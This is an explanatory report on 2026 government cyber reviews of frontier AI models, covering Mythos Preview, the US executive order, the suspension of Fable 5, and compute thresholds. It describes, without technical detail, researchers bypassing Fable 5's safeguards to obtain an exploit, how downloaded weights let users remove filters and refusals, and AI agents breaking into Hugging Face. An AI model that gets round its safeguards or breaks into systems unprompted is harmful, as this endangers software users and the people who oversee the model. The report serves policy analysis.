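# Government cyber reviews of frontier AI models and the question of open-weight models

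## What a cyber review of an AI model is and why governments began them

A cyber review is a government's examination of how well an AI model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. It usually happens before the developer releases the model. British officials have run such tests since 2023, and the United States made its first arrangements for them in 2024. Mostly specialists paid attention to the subject until April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to offer to the public because of its hacking ability. Two months later, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily submit their most capable models to the government before anyone else receives them.

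### Weights, access and safeguards

A language model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the very large set of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Three such models, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek's V4, came out within about three weeks in April 2026 (R&D World, 2026). Users of a closed model send requests to a service that the developer or a partner runs and get answers back, without ever holding the weights.

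That difference matters for safeguards, the measures that restrict what users can do with a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, put filters around them, monitor accounts for misuse and limit who has access. Nearly all of these measures depend on users reaching the model only through the developer. Filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them. A developer can also give more users access to a closed model gradually and withdraw that access if something goes wrong, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

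### Why one skill serves attacker and defender

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of a buffer overflow, where a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Finding the faulty line of code is vulnerability discovery, while exploit development means working out the exact input that corrupts the memory so that the program crashes or, worse, runs the attacker's commands.

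An attacker needs to both find a flaw and exploit it. A defender also needs more than discovery, because maintainers want proof that a flaw is real. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), AI-written bug reports were until recently a nuisance to open-source projects, because they looked plausible, were often wrong and took a person hours to rule out. They became useful once models could write and run a test case that shows an engineer the program failing. The same test case is also the first step of an attack on anyone who has not yet installed the repair.

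A developer cannot easily build a model that is good only at cyber defence. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. They attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

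Who gains from such a tool depends a good deal on who has it first. In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, argued that attackers have long had the advantage because a defender must cover every part of a program while an attacker needs only one gap, and that this advantage shrinks if machines can find all the flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, as they did with fuzzers, which are automated tools that feed a program random input until it breaks, but they are less confident about the period before then. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn a public flaw identifier and the record of the code change into a working exploit without human help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Defenders who get the model some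 months early can find flaws and get repairs installed before attackers have anything comparable. The case for reviewing a model before its release rests largely on that head start.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. The company's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranked it above "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that in the preceding weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It described three that the maintainers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old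 flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

These examples are not equally alarming. Carlini and colleagues, who did the testing at Anthropic, thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a usable attack. Their more telling report is that company engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine and had a complete working exploit by morning.

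Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of certain files. These will let it prove later that it had the files at the time, without revealing their contents now. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the claim of thousands of serious flaws extrapolates from that sample to reports that nobody had yet reviewed.

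Anthropic kept the model from the public even though it was very useful for fixing vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company worried more about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities than its ability to find them. Anthropic's testers had watched the model build exploits and combine them into complete attacks. The company wanted safeguards that would block the most dangerous requests before any general release. On 2 June, it acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that were robust enough. A crude filter that blocked every attacker would also block many defenders. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

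In the meantime, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic reported that the partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying and patching them. On 6 October it announced that it would move Glasswing members into one tier of a wider access programme for security professionals.

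The most detailed figures from a user of the model come from Mozilla. They are also self-reported, although Mozilla lists its fixes in public advisories and has published a dozen of the underlying bug reports. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, against 22 in Firefox 148 from earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model. The new model only partly explains the increase. Between the two efforts Mozilla had built its own system for directing models and sifting their findings, and it credits better techniques as well as better models. It rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases these ratings on how the program crashes and does not usually try to build an exploit, so a high rating does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox also runs each website inside a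 sandbox, a sealed-off process, so an attacker would generally need to chain several flaws together. Even so, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with a normal 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla had seen no flaws that an elite human researcher could not have found.

Other users had mixed results. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to R&D World. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits. It was less sure about the model's advance in finding flaws, because Glasswing brought a surge of spending along with the new model, and older models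 with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. That conclusion seems right, and it doesn't undermine Anthropic's stated reason for restricting the model, because the stronger evidence concerns exploits.

### What governments tested before

Governments were building on earlier work in 2026. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, study their abilities and risks, and suggest improvements. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the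 Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see everything the model is able to do, including what it would otherwise refuse.

These agreements did not cover every leading developer, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

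Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It began by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and then built cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model attempts a whole attack. Its researchers were seeing rapid change before Mythos. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* then reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network, which gave Anthropic's claims some independent support. The network had no active defenders, and the institute would not say whether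 the model could break into a well-defended one.

Before 2026, there was no general rule about which models a government should see, when it should see them, or what should happen afterwards. Executive Order 14409 was the American attempt to supply one. The order does not name Mythos Preview, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* links the order to concern over that model and notes that the scheme closely follows Glasswing, with vetted partners receiving a model early so they can look for flaws.

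### The four parts of a review

Any cyber review, voluntary or compulsory, has a trigger, a test, a review window and a consequence.

The trigger is the rule that decides which models the review covers. Governments have three main ways to set its threshold: the amount of computation used to train the model, its score on a hacking test, or its likeness to a reference model such as Mythos Preview. The test is the examination of the model, and its result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out everything the model can do. A hurried test with a small computing budget can make a dangerous model look harmless. The review window is the period in which the government has the model before others receive it. The consequence is whatever the result leads to, which can range from private advice to the developer, through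 a delay or a period in which only trusted partners have access, to an order to withdraw the model. The Congressional Research Service records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, separately from the voluntary scheme.

In a hypothetical case, a company finishes training a closed model and finds that it writes exploits far more often than the company's last model did. The new model's score on a standard hacking test is above the government's threshold, which triggers a review. The company gives officials a version with its refusals removed. They give it hacking tools and plenty of computing power and test it on a cyber range, where it takes over the whole network in four attempts out of ten. The officials have 30 days to finish, the maximum in the American order, and no outside company has the model during that time. They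 then report their findings, and in response the company agrees to give the model first to the firms that maintain browsers, operating systems and banking software. Those firms spend two months fixing the flaws it finds while the company tightens its filters, and the company opens the service to the public only after that.

Suppose instead that the company had planned from the start to publish the weights. The trigger, the test and the window could work as before, and the partners could still have their two months. But the filters would protect nobody once people were running their own copies, and if officials discovered in the third month that they had underestimated the model, neither they nor the company could withdraw it. According to press reports, the United States exempted open-weight models from its review in August 2026.

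## How the United States review works

The exemption for open-weight models is part of a framework that the White House has not published. The executive order behind the framework is public and specifies who builds the test, who decides which models are covered, and how long the government may have them. Nearly everything else the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

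### The text of the order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), is mostly about defending American computer systems. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen their own networks. It also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can check the flaws they find and coordinate repairs. Only section 3, which is about 300 words long, covers the model review.

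Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to build a test and design a procedure for developers. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and electronic spying. Homeland Security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. NIST, whose centre CAISI had done the earlier testing, received only a consulting role.

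The test is a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording is not quite clear on whether the director sets the threshold, designates individual models or does both. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean that the director designates models. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to learn its score or the threshold.

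A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model. This may be well before public release, since the order sets no length for the partners' early access. Press accounts, such as Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, often describe the window as the 30 days before public release, which is accurate only if the developer doesn't give the partners early access.

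A May draft of the order reportedly set the review period at 90 days, but testers ended up with at most 30. In July, the Congressional Research Service listed possible gaps in the scheme, including that the review may be too short to identify a model's risks, major developers may decline to take part, and the criteria may cover too few models.

Section 3 has little detail on what the developer hands over. "Access" could mean a copy of the weights or just an account on the developer's service, and the order does not call for a version with the safeguards removed. It does call for rules to protect the developer, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, what officials may do with the model, and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access leaks or steals it). Developers have reason to want these protections because, as the Congressional Research Service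 points out, collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could give malicious actors a target.

The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. Section 2 gives some idea of who might qualify, because it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order also has no provision for a model that officials find too dangerous to release, and it gives them no power to extend the window or stop the release.

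Section 3 ends with a clause providing that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for releasing new AI models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but the clause applies only to section 3 and leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The framework finished in August

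A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (3 August 2026) that the framework was complete by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among the attendees, while a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended. Forlini described the document as a draft and could not establish whether it was final, so the official may have overstated how complete it was.

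The public details of the framework come from people briefed on those meetings. The fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relies on several of them. They say the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who has used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, carry out the review.

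It is unclear whose employees the sources meant. Nolan thinks they meant the developer's own staff, whose use of the model would be limited while the government examined it. That would be a significant rule, because companies often use new models internally long before release, and most oversight proposals have not covered that period. But the sources may have meant only government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access to a model, and the usual ways to provide it are secure storage, access logs and a short list of permitted users. This reading fits the order better, although nobody outside the process can confirm it.

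Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testing a nearly finished model means the results will apply to what users get, but it leaves the developer very little time to change anything. The order refers to models "under development", so a company could in principle ask for a designation much earlier.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, a list that repeats the order almost word for word. The specific requirements under each heading are not public, for example whether a developer may tell its customers or investors that a review is under way. The list of trusted partners is not public either. Axios could not establish whether it would include any foreign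 government. When its reporters asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two events in June, before the framework existed, are the best evidence of how voluntary the American arrangement is. The first began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

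Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

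The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The department keeps the letters private. They normally concern particular customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

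Another law firm examined the legal basis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
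- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found the department's reading of both novel. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also held that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export as long as the foreigner receives no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence was plausible, but it would be an odd basis for a rule that applied equally to Canadian civilians.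 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority.

The government loosened the order in two stages. On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted the standoff as lasting 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

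Anthropic had meanwhile changed its safeguards, perhaps in return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research.

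Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. However, the comparison comes from Anthropic, as does the statement that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled the company out, since the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. The administration did not publish its reasons at the time, though doing so could have answered that suspicion.

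### The limited release of GPT-5.6

According to two people who spoke to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the company would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first because the federal government had asked it to. Anthropic's models were still under the order at the time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one source, attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House. Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

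The limited release began on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that it went to 20 partners and that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving them customer by customer. Nobody had issued an order. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI publicly confirmed that it had shown officials the models and then limited the release at their request, and it described its position as voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's.

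In its announcement, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them. The company described its consent as a short-term step and the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began.

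The GPT-5.6 release looks much like the procedure in section 3, since the government saw the model first and helped choose the partners. It was still improvised, because the framework was more than a month from completion. Google did something similar with less fuss. According to Forlini, it said on 21 July that it had given the government access to 3.5 Flash Cyber before release.

Outsiders have no dependable way to follow what has happened since August, because the order does not require the government or developers to announce that a model has been designated or reviewed. For later models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the public can learn whether the review took place only if the government or the developer discloses it or someone leaks it. This is a weakness even for people who think the scheme works well, since they cannot point to a record of completed reviews.

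### Whether the review is voluntary

Critics were calling the scheme compulsory before the framework was finished. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI began its limited release, recalls its author's argument at the signing that the order established "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It argues that the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 have since proved the point. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made much the same argument in August. He predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under President Biden, Nolan reported.

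The charge is largely fair for June. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers. OpenAI did not, but it received its request less than two weeks after officials had taken a competitor's best product off the market within three days of launch. A company in that position can refuse, but it knows that officials might do the same to its own product. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the Anthropic case affects companies' compliance with the order.

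Still, the two cases do not show that the review is compulsory. Anthropic's trouble began after release, with a report that its safeguards had failed, and the government would have had the same legal tools if Trump had never signed the order. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic had chosen in April to keep Mythos Preview from the public, and after the June standoff it asked for "strong regulation" applied equally to all frontier developers. Both cases also came before the framework was complete, so they may reflect officials' improvisation more than the procedure that followed. A clearer test would be how officials responded if a developer released a covered model without submitting it for review.

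Thierer's word "arbitrary" deserves more attention than "licensing". A licensing law would require developers to apply, but it would usually also give them published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. The American scheme sets a 30-day maximum but, as far as the public knows, offers developers none of the other protections. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that would lose a lot from a delay might well prefer a formal licence to an informal request it cannot safely refuse.

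### The dispute over secrecy

The administration has said little publicly to justify keeping the framework private. The order classifies the benchmark and, as Axios reads it, the threshold, but not the framework. When Axios raised this, the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and that officials were talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

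A columnist at Semafor made a better case for the administration, arguing that there was not yet much to hide because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. On this view, the real purpose of the review is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could be valuable for both attack and defence and which any government would want to keep to itself. Flexibility also has some merit. Detailed rules published in August may be out of date by December, and a company that knows exactly what a test contains can train its model to do well on it or to stay just under the threshold.

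These are good reasons to keep the test secret, but they do much less to justify keeping the procedure secret. Nobody gains an offensive advantage from learning which office receives a model, how long the stages last, what protects the developer's trade secrets or how a company can dispute a designation. The order treats the two separately, with a classified benchmark in one paragraph and an unclassified framework in the next. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a framework meant to keep tech companies from endangering the public cannot work if only tech companies have read it. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants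 a civilian agency to do the work where people can see and question it.

Smaller companies object to the review on commercial grounds. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that only the big companies had read the rules, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition from left and right wanted the text published. According to Nolan, small and open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

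How much this matters depends on the company. Sources told Axios that many firms with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. Those firms lose little by not knowing how the review works. A company whose next model might cross the threshold is much worse off, because it cannot tell investors or customers when it will be able to release the model, while its larger rivals can at least make an informed guess. The concern about government approval is so far speculative. Nolan cites no lost sales, and the order does not create a certificate that a company could advertise, but buyers such as banks and hospitals might still treat participation as a mark of quality.

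The criticism has not changed the White House's approach. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare. Conner was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to the text and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on developers for early access to models. By early December, there were no reports that the White House had published or revised the framework.

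### The White House accord

The administration did publish a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.

In the one-page accord, the companies commit to supervising themselves. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of supervision. Each company adopts internal controls to track how its models behave during training and deployment, so that the models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and outside auditors check them independently. A committee of independent board members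 reads the audit reports and has problems fixed.

The accord overlaps with the June order on cybersecurity but has a different purpose. Under the order, the government tests models before release to find out what they could do for an attacker. Under the accord, companies and their auditors watch for models that misbehave on their own, a worry that had grown since July, when a large number of AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The accord also covers biological and chemical threats. None of its four layers gives officials access to a model, and as the lawyers describe it, it neither repeals nor amends section 3. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) nonetheless describes the White House as moving "in the other direction" from June, toward what Trump called self-policing.

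The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". But Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments like these can in time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court could then hold a careless developer to those commitments. Baker Botts also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several leading AI companies under existing consumer law. As in June, the government's power to compel companies comes from older statutes.

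The companies set deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

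## Thresholds set by training compute and company size

The threshold for the American review is classified, but most other rules for advanced AI have public thresholds, usually starting with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Many laws also consider company size, so that the heaviest duties fall on firms that can afford them.

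### Counting the operations

Anyone who knows two figures about a model can estimate its training compute. Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter (a single number among the weights) takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to correct the weights. So:

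training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many recent models send each token through only part of their weights. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3's but still below both thresholds. This estimate excludes any training after the main run. Further training that used nearly half as much compute as the main run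 would take GLM-5 past the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Regulators like this measure partly because it is available early. A developer has to budget for chips before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the model will use months before anyone can test it. The figure is also hard to fake. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million hours of Nvidia H800 chips for its main run, and each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common 16-bit format. The estimate above implies that the chips ran at around 35% of that rating, which is ordinary for a large training run. An inspector with chip records or cloud bills could do the same calculation for any developer, without having to worry about whether tests had elicited the model's full capabilities.

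### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk means large-scale harm of the kind only the most capable models could cause. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, but it may argue that its model is an exception.

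The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. In principle, the Commission could designate GLM-5 for its hacking ability, but it would have to justify the designation itself.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show compliance. The code lists offensive hacking among the risks to assess and allows some comparison with reference models.

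The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, such as writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so an open-weight model whose licence bars commercial use is not exempt. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released with open weights in July 2024, is well above the Act's compute threshold. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

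These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. Recalling an open-weight model could do little more than stop new downloads. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

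### The state laws

The European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. All developers of such models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

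New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same compute threshold and revenue test. Illinois passed a third law of this kind, SB 315. It will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide to the new rules from the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Neither California nor New York exempts open-weight developers. California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, which covers publishing the weights. But these rules apply only to developers who train at the required scale, and GLM-5 would have needed about 15 times its estimated compute to reach it. The revenue test counts the parent company's revenue for a lab inside a company like Meta, but it could miss an independent lab that spends billions and earns very little because it gives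 its models away.

### Reporting to a government and being tested by one

Neither the European Act nor these state laws require a developer to submit its model to government testers before release. The Commission may examine a model, but it has no general duty to do so before the model goes on sale. In California, the developer assesses its own model and discloses the results. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. They defend it as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too quickly for detailed rules.

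California may go further. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on 18 November for mandatory testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Independent organisations, rather than state officials, would do the testing.

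The United States briefly had a national reporting rule under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (Executive Office of the President, 2023). It required companies developing powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, and the results of their own safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, companies had to include results from any tests of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits. The order defined the models by their capabilities, such as automating attacks on a wide range of targets, even if safeguards kept users from using those capabilities.

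The 10²⁶ figure in that order was a stopgap until the Commerce Department set better technical conditions. A separate provision used the same figure, together with a minimum size of computing cluster, to identify models that might help with malicious hacking. American cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained such models on their machines. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

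His own order of June 2026 provides for government testing but does not require developers to take part. The European and state laws do impose obligations, but they leave most of the testing to the developer or its auditors. Adding a compute threshold to the American review would clarify which models it covers, but participation would still be voluntary.

### Why compute says little about hacking skill

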